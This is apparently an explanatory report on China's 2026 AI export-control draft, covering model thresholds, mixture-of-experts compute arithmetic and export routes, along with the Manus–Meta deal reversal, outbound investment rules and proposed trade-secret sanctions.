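| Fake and hidden content | Systems for checking whether content is genuine, used against risks from cross-border data, with at least 95% accuracy and recall | Detectors of AI-made content with at least 98% accuracy and recall; advanced ways of hiding data in images and video |
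| Speech and language | None | Voiceprint recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages, above set levels |
| Chips | None | Certain designs for AI and memory chips |
| Computing clusters | None | Networking, scheduling and fault-handling technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, often by operating other software. The Chinese magazine South Wind Window gives the proposed thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). Any one of these abilities would be enough to require a licence:

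- The agent can split a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success in the steps.
- At least 60 agents can work together, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and agreeing at least 85% of the time.
- The agent can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one at least 90% of the time and succeeding equally often when it has to combine three or more.

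According to the magazine, office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could meet these criteria. A separate entry covers systems that make very fast strategic decisions and beat more than 90% of people at standard games. A Chinese games company's software that plays *StarCraft II* might fall under this entry, although the company could still sell its games abroad.

Yuyuan Tantian explains that MOFCOM would generally restrict exports of a high-performance agent, but would prohibit them if the developer built the agent specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

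The draft would require a licence to export some chip designs, but not finished chips. South Wind Window says the criteria include manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below, which would cover the designs of most leading Chinese chip companies. Huawei, for example, could go on selling finished Ascend chips abroad but would need a licence to transfer their designs. A company selling a computing centre with 10,000 AI chips to a customer in the Gulf would need a licence if the sale included the source code of the software that manages the cluster.

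### Three tests for a large model

MOFCOM would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights.
3. It is among the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

"Core technology" includes the finished weights, key checkpoints, source code, the architecture, and techniques for improving training or making the finished model run faster. The Hangzhou lab might therefore need a licence to email its training code to a partner in Singapore, even if the weights never left its servers.

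ChinaTalk notes that the same threshold for training operations appeared in an American executive order in 2023 and now appears in California's SB 53. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs in China used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The parameter test is the one that today's largest models meet. Epoch AI lists four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is the world's largest open-source model, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the threshold.

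### Why the compute test misses these models

A model can have an enormous number of parameters and still be fairly cheap to train if it uses only a few of them at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). The parameters it uses for a token are its active parameters.

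A common approximation for the computing that goes into training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations each active parameter takes part in for each training token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training software works out how to correct it.

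In this hypothetical example, the Hangzhou lab trains a mixture-of-experts model on 40 trillion tokens. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active for each token. The second column shows a dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token.

| | Mixture-of-experts model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
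| Active parameters | 60 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Training tokens | 40 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Calculation | 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) | 6 × (2.4 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^13) |
| Training operations | 1.44 × 10^25 | 5.76 × 10^26 |
| Share of the compute threshold | 14% | 576% |
| Passes the parameter test? | Yes | Yes |

The lab's model is 20% over the parameter threshold, but training it takes only about a seventh of the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach that threshold, the lab would have to train the model on about 278 trillion tokens or increase its active parameters from 60 billion to 417 billion.

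Chinese labs have a strong reason to build models this way because they are short of advanced chips. One of the two Qwen models above the line is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. If its name follows the usual convention, it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them, or about 4%, at a time.

Counting operations makes such models look weaker than they are, but counting parameters can have the opposite effect. The weights of a model with 3 trillion parameters would need a licence even if the lab had trained it on such poor data that no competitor would want it.

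### Models trained on core or important data

Even a small model could need a licence, or be banned from export, because of its training data. MOFCOM would prohibit exports of a large model that was trained on core data and is offered as a service, and restrict exports of one that was trained on important data. The Straits Times describes the important-data and 2-trillion-parameter conditions as if a model had to meet both, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin treat them as separate, and Yuyuan Tantian says the data rule applies whatever the model's size.

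The export rules can apply even when no data crosses the border, so they apply in addition to the CAC's rules on sending data abroad. If a lab trained a model on sensitive pipeline records and then licensed the weights to a Malaysian company, the records would stay in China, but the lab would still be exporting a model made from them.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions for important data. One applies if the data was lawfully available to the public. The other applies if important data made up no more than 0.1% of what the developer used, and three further conditions hold:

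- The data didn't substantially improve the ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned.
- The developer took the necessary security measures.
- The model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers.

If the share is measured in tokens, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could include up to 10 billion tokens of important data. A lab that used 8 billion tokens of pipeline records, or 0.08%, would be under the limit. It would still lose the exception if users could get the model to reproduce the location of a valve, or if training on the records had enabled the model to design much better pipelines. With 20 billion tokens, or 0.2%, the lab would need a licence whatever precautions it had taken.

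The 0.1% limit is hard to check because a lab that has collected trillions of tokens from the web may not know how many of them count as important data. The condition about improving core technologies is even harder to check, because the lab would have to estimate how good the model would have been without that data.

Neither exception applies to the three tests for large models, so the Hangzhou lab's 2.4-trillion-parameter model would need a licence even if it had not been trained on any important data.

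### One model, four routes abroad

Quite different rules could apply to the same model from the Hangzhou lab, depending on how the lab offers it to foreigners. MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. This assumes that the lab hasn't published the model and didn't train it on core or important data.

| Route | What goes abroad | Proposed rule | Registration now |
|---|---|---|---|
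| Access through an API or app, from servers in China | Answers only | Outside the controls | Apparently not needed |
| The lab's own cloud in Singapore | Weights, under the lab's control | Export, but automatic licence available | Unclear |
| Weights licensed to a foreign bank | Weights, under the bank's control | Ordinary licence | Needed |
| Open release | Weights, to everyone | Automatic licence available, then no further control on what is public | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered |

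**API access** doesn't need a licence. A foreign customer can send the model questions and get answers but can't copy the weights. In answers to reporters, which IT之家 (2026) printed in full, MOFCOM also excluded apps, websites, software sold as an online service and lightweight versions that run on the user's own device. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that MOFCOM hasn't fully defined the device exclusion, so it may not cover every model labelled "lightweight". If the lab also sends an API customer secret technical documents, it has to classify those separately.

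A lab could give customers in the region faster answers by running its model on its own cloud in Singapore, but it would have to copy the weights to a data centre there. MOFCOM regards that as an export, even though no other company receives the weights. It proposes an automatic licence because it considers the risk fairly easy to control.

A foreign customer, such as a bank in Dubai, may want to run the model on its own servers to keep its clients' data on its premises. The lab would have to apply for an ordinary licence and could be refused. It would need the licence even if it kept the intellectual property, because the bank would have a working copy of the model.

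**Open release.** MOFCOM proposes an automatic licence for open-sourcing restricted AI technology. It says approval would be essentially immediate once the lab files its application. After that, the published weights would count as being in the public domain and would fall outside the catalogue. (MOFCOM uses "public domain" to mean publicly available, not free of copyright.)

According to Akin, the automatic licence covers only restricted technology. A lab could not use the licence to publish the weights of a model trained on core data, because exporting that model would be prohibited. However, the exclusion for technology that is already public covers all the AI entries, including the prohibited ones. If the model had been released before the ban took effect, the ban would apparently not apply to the published files.

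### What binds companies now

The licences, the bans and the automatic licences for the new entries are all proposals. Registration has been compulsory since 16 October 2026 and will remain so until the revised catalogue takes effect. According to MOFCOM's text of the announcement (2026), a company must register before it exports a listed technology in any of these ways:

- It transfers ownership to someone abroad.
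- It lets someone abroad use technology from China.
- The technology's owner, or whoever controls it, becomes a foreign person or company.
- MOFCOM has specifically required registration for some other reason.

The form records who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what the recipient will use it for and how much the deal is worth. A company must also register an export that it had begun but not completed by 16 October. If the Hangzhou lab signed a contract in August to send a customer in Seoul a new checkpoint every month for a year, it had to register before making the remaining deliveries.

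Registration is separate from licensing. MOFCOM says it wants to learn how much of this technology companies export and to guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration system, and thinks the government is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

DeepSeek completed its registration within a week of the announcement. MiniMax did too, according to Yuyuan Tantian, and both then went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The process may have been easier for them than it would be for a small startup, because both are well known and Beijing wanted to hold them up as examples.

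It is less clear what else a company has to register. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases and code shared within a corporate group. The Hangzhou lab can't easily tell whether copying weights to its own servers in Singapore counts as letting someone abroad use them, particularly if a local subsidiary runs the servers. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of registration remained unsettled.

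Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the catalogue still appeared to be a draft in early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says MOFCOM has yet to determine the final scope. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, describes the changes as proposals. Law firms sometimes post articles weeks after writing them, so these dates don't prove that the catalogue was still a draft in early December.

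### A top ten without a ranking

Yuyuan Tantian argues that numerical thresholds spare companies from guessing what regulators want. This is fair for parameters, which a lab can count, but not for the top-ten test.

The draft refers to evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and by large industry platforms. These evaluations may measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other things. The draft doesn't specify which rankings count, and ChinaTalk points out that existing rankings often differ. One leaderboard might put the Hangzhou lab's model eighth and another fourteenth. A cheap, mediocre model could also reach the top ten for usage because developers send it millions of simple tasks.

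Timing is another difficulty because, according to Akin's summary, the test uses the model's ranking at the time of export. The lab could sign a contract when its model was in twelfth place, and the model could rise to ninth by the delivery date. A model that nobody outside the lab has tested has no public rank, so the test might not cover a strong new model until after its launch. If the lab launches it with open weights, those weights, its most valuable file, are public before any ranking appears. The test would therefore apply mainly to closed models and to the unpublished code behind popular open ones.

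The ranking test, though vague, lets MOFCOM require a licence for strong models that fall below the parameter threshold. A lab could avoid the threshold by building a model with 1.98 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion, and would lose very little performance. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but South Wind Window says it is in the global top ten. MOFCOM could keep the ranking test and make it much less uncertain by naming a few leaderboards and fixing a date each quarter to check them.

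Many labs may not try to keep their models under 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion. If models of that size become common, a 2-trillion threshold will cover ordinary models as well as the best. MOFCOM says it will update the catalogue as technology develops and remove entries that are no longer advanced.

### Labs classify their own technology

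MOFCOM expects each exporter to judge whether its technology is on the list. This makes some sense because the lab knows how it trained its model and MOFCOM doesn't. But the lab can benefit from deciding that it needs no licence, and an engineer can send a training script abroad without customs seeing it. A cautious lab may register everything, while a careless one may not realise that a code library it shares with a foreign university contains a covered technique.

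A lab that has published a model's weights may still need a licence to export the unpublished technology behind it, which is easy to overlook. South Wind Window concludes that the new rules won't substantially restrict DeepSeek's V4 Pro, because the company has released its complete weights under the MIT licence. That is right about the weights, but if V4 Pro is a top-ten model, its unpublished checkpoints, training code and methods are still core technology under the draft. DeepSeek would need a licence to give them to a foreign partner.

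Companies can ask MOFCOM and the science ministry for help with registration. The Dacheng lawyers said their main concern now was whether the government would issue clearer practical guidance.

### Protecting know-how while giving models away

Under the draft, a lab needs an ordinary licence to sell model weights to a foreign bank, but only an automatic licence to release them openly. After an open release, the bank could download the same weights for free, as could the lab's competitors and any foreign intelligence service.

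This makes more sense as a way to spread Chinese models while keeping the means of producing them in China than as a way to keep the weights secret. MOFCOM says it wants to encourage open source and international cooperation. It proposes similar help for joint research using foreign resources, work on international standards, and Chinese companies that build computing centres abroad. It also promises easier exports for cooperation between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Publishing a model gains users for Chinese technology, but the longer-lasting training recipe still needs a licence to leave China unless the lab decides to publish it.

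The lab could also publish its weights and then charge the bank for installation and support. It would have to be careful about what the support included, because explaining an unpublished method for running the model faster might count as exporting restricted technology. It would also have to compete with outside hosts, as Z.ai and DeepSeek do. The draft would therefore most restrict labs that want to keep a model closed and sell private copies abroad. Baidu is in this position with ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters and hasn't been published.

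In the short term, the draft may encourage more open releases. ChinaTalk points out that labs have a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final, while they only have to register. Anything they publish before then should stay outside the controls.

Even with automatic licences, the draft would require labs to apply to MOFCOM for each covered model, whereas they used to publish weights without asking it. Even if MOFCOM approved every application immediately, it would know about each release beforehand and could slow approvals during a dispute with another country. Nothing in its statements suggests that it plans to do so. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as settled until the final catalogue and its procedures appear.

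Critics outside China doubt that the revision is as modest as MOFCOM presents it. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance" and showed that Beijing would keep acting in industries where China had a growing edge. The newspaper expects the limits on very large models to hamper development. MOFCOM's spokesperson responded to such concerns in the published answers, which Xinhua also reported, calling the revision regular work that targeted no particular country. The spokesperson said that the controls were precise and limited, and that companies could still export the great majority of AI technology freely.

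MOFCOM is probably right that most exports would continue, because foreigners mainly use Chinese models through online services or published weights. Its use of "routine" is harder to accept, because the catalogue has never before covered the weights of general-purpose language models, and in 2026 MOFCOM required companies to report exports of these weights before it had finished deciding which to control.

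## Can a Chinese AI company move abroad or be sold to a foreign buyer?

Chinese law has no blanket ban on AI companies moving abroad or being sold to foreign buyers, but regulators can block either. They can also undo a sale after the buyer has paid, as they did with Manus, whose founders had moved it to Singapore before selling it to Meta.

### The sale and return of Manus

Manus is a general-purpose AI agent that can build an app or research a market with little human help. Engineers at a Beijing company, Butterfly Effect Technology, developed an early version, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese lawyer's analysis of the case. The Beijing company was set up in April 2022. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed in about 2023 and became Manus's official developer.

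Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. It soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. It stopped offering its service in China, according to media reports cited in Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which most press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

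On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said it would assess whether the purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. It did not accuse anyone of breaking them. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. Other reports called this a ban on two founders leaving. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

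On 27 April the NDRC's security review office prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to cancel it, as Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports. The one-sentence decision gave no reasons. It didn't name Meta, the buyer, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* points out. Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026).

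Most of what is known about the separation comes from unnamed sources. Beijing reportedly gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* reports that this was difficult because Meta had already integrated the technology and Manus's investors had been paid. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that by early June Meta had barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems.

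Bloomberg reported in July that Manus's founders and three earlier investors had bought the shares back from Meta at the same $2 billion valuation. The investors were the technology group Tencent and two venture capital firms, HSG and ZhenFund. Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake, and Benchmark kept a profit of several times its investment. According to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*, regulators wanted a strict return to the original position, so they blocked an attempt to include new investors.

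Manus confirmed in September that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it. In October its parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million, according to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026). Bloomberg had expected the round to value Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid. It is not publicly known whether the two executives can now travel.

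### How a Singapore company came under Chinese jurisdiction

China's foreign investment security review took its present form in January 2021. A foreign investor must file for review before making any investment in defence. In other sensitive fields, such as key technologies and important internet services, it must file if it will gain control of the business. According to Kenneth Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), the review has three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. Officials can approve the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already completed a prohibited deal, they can order it to give up the shares or assets.

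Meta, an American company, was buying a Singaporean one, so the purchase didn't look like an investment in China. Chambers offers the most detailed explanation of how the rules could still apply. The Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". On this reading, the purchase was an indirect investment that would have given Meta control of a project begun in Beijing. The order's wording fits this reading. The law firm O'Melveny thinks the NDRC wrote "project" instead of naming a company to show that it was considering the underlying Chinese business rather than the legal structure.

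The theory's weak point is that the review rules refer to buying a "domestic enterprise", and it is unclear how much of the company was still in China. If the Beijing company still owned code or employed important engineers, the NDRC was applying the rules in a fairly ordinary way. But if everything of value had already gone to Singapore, the NDRC was in effect objecting to the move, months after it happened.

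A company cannot challenge a security review decision in court because the Foreign Investment Law makes it final. Its best chance to argue comes before the decision, when it can explain the deal, change it or withdraw. Manus apparently reached that stage, since the Wall Street Journal reported talks about concessions that included the founders' departure. The United States also acted across borders when it forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business, but ByteDance was able to challenge the American law up to the Supreme Court, where it lost.

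The export rules cover only listed technology, so MOFCOM can't use them to block the sale of a company that has none. They were a doubtful basis for stopping the Manus sale. According to Chambers, the catalogue's entry on AI interfaces covered only those designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and it was impossible to tell from public information whether Manus's technology was included. This may explain why the NDRC used the security review, which Beijing had never publicly used before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*.

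### Which parts of Manus counted as Chinese?

The order doesn't say which assets made Manus Chinese. The table combines Zhou's analysis with company statements and press reports.

| Asset | Connection with China | What happened to it after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Code and system design | Engineers reportedly developed much of it in China, including the software that coordinates several AI models | Meta reportedly had to remove it from its systems |
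| Data | User, operating and training data reportedly had links to China | Meta and Manus stopped sharing data, and Manus deleted some from the Meta period |
| Staff | The founders and core team came from China | The founders still lead Manus |
| Earlier research | The Beijing company built an early version, and founder Xiao Hong still owned 28% of that company in early 2025 | Nobody could make Meta's engineers forget what they had learned |

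Manus doesn't train its own base models, so the dispute was more about its know-how for getting models to complete long tasks than about model weights. Meta's engineers had about four months between the announcement and the order to study how Manus did this. The order therefore did more to deny Meta the team and its future work than to keep Manus's existing methods secret.

### The 2026 outbound investment rules

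The State Council released new rules on Chinese investment abroad on 1 June 2026, and they took effect on 1 July. Premier Li Qiang had signed them on 5 May, according to Xinhua, eight days after the Manus order. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* notes that the rules were already on the State Council's legislative agenda for 2025. Meta announced its purchase of Manus only at the end of that year, so the rules were not simply a reaction to the deal.

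Under Article 2 of China's outbound investment regulations, an investor can be a company, another organisation or an "individual resident" in China. (Xinhua's English text is titled *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, but the title should say "Outbound".) Investing abroad includes contributing assets to a foreign company in return for ownership, control or management rights. Founders who put their Beijing company's code into a new Singapore company could therefore be making an outbound investment even if they send no money.

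Article 13 bans investors from exporting prohibited technology or data, and from exporting restricted technology or data without permission. They also can't get round this by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training. For example, a company that needs a licence to export its recommendation algorithm can't instead send engineers to Singapore to teach a new team how to build it.

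The training ban depends on the export lists, so it doesn't yet cover most of the methods behind large language models. If MOFCOM adopts the entries proposed in Announcement 48, teaching those methods abroad could become unlawful without any change to Article 13.

Article 15 fills the gap that the Manus case exposed. It provides for a security review of outbound investments and, as Freshfields' *PRC's first overarching outbound investment regulation* explains, of later transfers and disposals. If founders move a company to Singapore and later sell it to an American buyer, officials could review the sale as the disposal of a Chinese investment abroad, rather than having to treat it as a foreign investment in China. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) calls the rules the clearest legal basis yet for such intervention and says they cover what some lawyers call a "Singapore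 Wash", a restructuring that moves a Chinese company offshore. In June, however, Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the government still had to define the review's scope, procedure and thresholds.

The fines are small for a successful AI company:

- **Making a prohibited investment:** Officials order the investor to stop, sell the shares or assets and hand over any illegal gains. An investor who disobeys pays 0.5% to 1% of the amount invested, and the managers responsible pay 50,000 to 100,000 yuan each.
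- **Skipping a required approval or filing:** The investor loses any illegal gains and pays 0.1% to 0.5% of the amount invested. If it still doesn't comply, it must sell and pay 0.5% to 1%, and the managers pay 20,000 to 50,000 yuan each.
- **Refusing to cooperate with a security review or obey its decision:** Officials confiscate illegal gains and impose a fine, for which the rules set no amount. They can also order a sale.

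In all three situations officials may ban the offender from investing abroad for one to three years, but they can do so for defying a review only if national security is endangered. If founders transferred code worth 50 million yuan to Singapore without a required filing, they would initially be fined 50,000 to 250,000 yuan, less than a good engineer earns in a year. The order to sell and the loss of illegal gains are much stronger deterrents, especially if officials count the profit from a later sale as an illegal gain. The rules set no separate fine for breaching Article 13, but the export control laws have their own penalties.

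### Registering a change of control

Companies must register under Announcement 48 before listed technology passes into foreign ownership or control, which gives MOFCOM another way to learn about such deals. ChinaTalk says this effectively codifies the Manus case, because similar deals would need an export licence even if the company moved its legal home abroad.

That goes further than the rules now in force, since the licence is still a proposal. An agent startup below the catalogue's proposed technical levels wouldn't even have to register.

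A company above them might have to register when it licensed or transferred its code to a Singapore company. If its Chinese founders still controlled the Singapore company, it might have to register again before selling to an American buyer, because control would then pass to a foreigner. MOFCOM hasn't explained how it would treat the second step. Registration would at least tell officials about the sale beforehand, so they could start a security review before the buyer had paid the investors or connected its systems.

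### Three invented companies

Orchid, Willow and Pine all make AI agents that meet the proposed criteria, and none works in defence. Two Chinese citizens founded Orchid in Singapore after finishing their doctorates there. Willow's founders built their product in Beijing, then moved all 40 employees to Singapore. Pine has stayed in Shenzhen but wants to sell 15% of its shares to an American fund.

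| | Orchid: founded abroad | Willow: moved abroad | Pine: sells a minority stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | Unlikely if no important work took place in China | Likely if an American company buys it | Required only if the fund gains control |
| Outbound investment rules | Uncertain, because the founders may count as Chinese residents | Apply to the move and possibly to a later sale | Don't apply to the share sale |
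| Registration under Announcement 48 | Needed only if it acquires listed technology from China | Needed for the transfer of technology, and possibly again for a sale | Needed only if the fund gains control or use of listed technology |

**Orchid** can probably find a foreign buyer most easily, since code written in Singapore doesn't become Chinese technology just because the founders are Chinese citizens. The founders still have to consider the outbound rules, which lawyers at Han Kun warn may cover companies owned by Chinese passport holders who live in Singapore, even as permanent residents. Mayer Brown adds that even a temporary presence in China by the founders may be enough. Orchid would also weaken its position by hiring a team in Chengdu to write its planning software, because part of its core technology would then come from China.

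**Willow** is in almost the same position as Manus. Its founders should complete any outbound investment procedures before they transfer the code, and get a licence before their engineers take any restricted technology abroad. Willow could still be at risk a few years after the move. Zhou says the authorities can intervene if the technology, data, staff or operations remain closely connected to China, but nobody has said when such a connection becomes too weak to matter.

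Pine has to consider the fund's rights as well as the size of its stake. Under the review rules, control includes the power to significantly influence decisions about business, staff, finance or technology. A fund with one of seven board seats and a right to see the accounts probably wouldn't control Pine. If the fund could veto the research budget and choose the chief technology officer, the NDRC could decide that the fund controlled Pine, even with only 15% of the shares.

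### Limits on American investment

Pine might also need permission simply because the investor is American. On 24 April 2026, three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that China planned to stop leading technology companies from accepting American capital without government approval. According to Reuters' corrected summary of the report, regulators had already told several private companies, including the model developers Moonshot and StepFun, to reject American money in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval. Regulators had also decided on similar limits for ByteDance.

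The government has not published any such rule. Li Chao, an NDRC spokesman, said, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment" (Deng, *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open' to foreign tech*). His denial doesn't fully address the report, which described case-by-case approval for American money rather than a ban on all foreign investment. Moonshot and StepFun didn't comment.

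Beijing has also made it harder for investors to sell their shares. Many Chinese startups are "red chips", companies that operate in China but have a parent company registered overseas, which makes it easier for foreign funds to invest. The Edge Singapore, carrying a Bloomberg report, says that Beijing decided to restrict red chips from listing in Hong Kong. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has also restricted some American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. The rule could block Pine's deal even if Beijing approved it.

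By early December 2026, no order against any AI company that moved abroad, other than Manus, had become public. Officials may have examined others that quietly dropped a sale during the review.

### National security or a healthy startup industry?

Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore said Beijing wanted to prevent leaks of talent, technology, data and capital, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). Chambers adds the industrial argument that startups can use China's data, cheap electricity and relatively inexpensive engineers to build a product, then sell it to a large American company just as it succeeds. The buyer might even shut the product down to remove a competitor.

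These are better reasons for keeping a strong team in China than for treating Manus's technology as vital to national security. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Moonshot's Kimi and Anthropic's Claude increasingly matched Manus at general desktop tasks. China therefore had a domestic substitute, and Meta could have obtained similar abilities elsewhere. The order may matter more as a warning to other founders than as protection for Manus's technology.

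The warning also affects investors. Suppose a venture fund puts $10 million into each of 20 Chinese startups. Nineteen fail, and an American company offers $500 million for the fund's stake in the last one. That sale would more than double the fund's $200 million. If regulators block it and a Chinese buyer pays half as much, the fund makes only $50 million in profit, before costs, after years of waiting. Next time it will offer startups less money, including those that never intended to sell abroad.

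Manus's own fundraising suggests that investors haven't pulled out, but Manus isn't a typical startup. It was already famous and had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue before the sale, and the buyers in its October round may not have been foreign. Benchmark avoided a loss because Tencent was willing to take its stake. A fund backing an unknown company can't count on strong revenue or a willing buyer. The Edge Singapore warns that the limits could cut Chinese technology companies off from the venture capital that has supported them for two decades, much of it from American pension funds and university endowments.

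Founders can reduce the risk, but in a way that doesn't help China. Zhou advises them to decide from the start where they will do their research, who will own the intellectual property and whether key staff will be able to move. An engineer in Beijing who hopes to sell to an American company would do better to leave before writing any code than to build the product in China and move it later. How well this works will depend partly on the detailed rules for individual investors, which the NDRC and MOFCOM have yet to write.

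## How do China and the United States act against foreigners accused of taking AI secrets?

China can apply its trade secret law to people who steal a lab's secrets from abroad, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company in California. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed barring foreign infringers from Chinese trade and investment and denying visas to their staff. A week earlier, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese firms over a theft from Google.

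### How far Chinese trade secret law reaches

Article 40 of the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers unfair competition outside China if it disrupts the Chinese market and harms businesses or consumers there. Suppose a company in California trains a model with the hypothetical Hangzhou lab's secret data recipe, then sells access to customers in China through a middleman. The lab could complain to SAMR or sue in a Chinese court, because it is losing customers at home to the California company. If the company sold nothing in China, the lab would find it harder to show any effect on the Chinese market.

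China's Criminal Law can also apply to acts committed abroad. Under Article 6, a crime counts as committed in China if either the act or its result occurs there, so Chinese police could investigate a hacker in another country who copied model weights from a server in Hangzhou. But they could arrest him only if he travelled to China or another country handed him over, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

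Chinese market regulators can't search an office in California either, and American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. But they have enforced some Chinese civil judgments, so the lab might do better to win damages in China or to sue in the United States.

### MOFCOM's draft Special Provisions

MOFCOM published a draft of the Special Provisions on Protecting China's Trade Secrets on 26 October 2026 and took comments until 24 November. No final version had appeared by early December, so the rules aren't in force. They would take effect on the day MOFCOM issued them, leaving foreign companies no time to prepare.

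MOFCOM could act only if two conditions were met, according to the translation in National Law Review (2026). A foreign company, organisation or individual must have infringed a Chinese trade secret, and the conduct must either endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests or pose an "actual threat" to them. National Law Review points out that the "actual threat" wording would let MOFCOM act before any harm had occurred. "Development interests" is also a broad term. MOFCOM could easily argue that the theft of a leading lab's training recipe had set back China's AI industry, but it would have a weaker case over a small chatbot company's customer list.

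Article 5 would let MOFCOM take one or more of these measures:

- restrict or ban the offender's trade with China in goods, technology and services, and forbid others to export certain items to it
- restrict or ban its new investment in China
- keep its staff and its means of transport out of the country
- restrict or cancel its staff's work permits and residence rights in China
- fine it
- take "other necessary measures".

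These measures would hurt some companies much more than others. Anthropic already refuses customers in China, so a trade ban would cost it little. A company that makes phones in China, or buys parts there for its data centres, could lose far more.

MOFCOM gave no amount or upper limit for the fine, but other rules may limit it. A 2021 State Council notice generally caps the fines a ministry can create in its own rules at 100,000 yuan. A larger fine would probably need a basis in a law, such as the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which allows fines of up to 5 million yuan.

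MOFCOM's proposed rules do not define "Chinese trade secrets". According to Legal 500's *China's Ministry Of Commerce Proposes Sanctions On Foreign Companies* (2026), the term could depend on the owner's nationality or on where the information is. It is also unclear whether the rules would protect foreign-owned companies in China or cover acts that take place entirely abroad. The Hangzhou lab's recipe is clearly Chinese while it is stored on a server in Hangzhou. A recipe is harder to classify if an American company's Shanghai subsidiary developed it, or if engineers wrote it in Beijing before a Singapore company bought it.

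**How would an investigation work?** Anyone could report a foreign company to MOFCOM, which would decide whether to investigate. The company would have to answer questions and provide documents, and could defend itself. If the company refused to cooperate, MOFCOM could decide based on the facts it already had. The draft contains no time limit, standard of proof or right to a hearing, and MOFCOM wouldn't have to give notice before imposing measures.

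Article 6 covers investigations into whether the conduct endangers national interests, but it does not specify who would first establish that somebody had infringed a trade secret. MOFCOM might wait for a ruling from a court or a market regulator, or it might decide this itself.

An American lab accused of using a stolen training recipe could best defend itself with its own training records, but it would have to reveal these secrets to the Chinese government. Although Article 4 requires officials to keep such information confidential, the lab might not trust them to do so.

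The draft doesn't mention appeals to a court. China's general law on administrative cases normally lets a company sue over a ministry's decision, but courts don't hear challenges to acts of state in foreign affairs. MOFCOM could argue that the measures were such acts.

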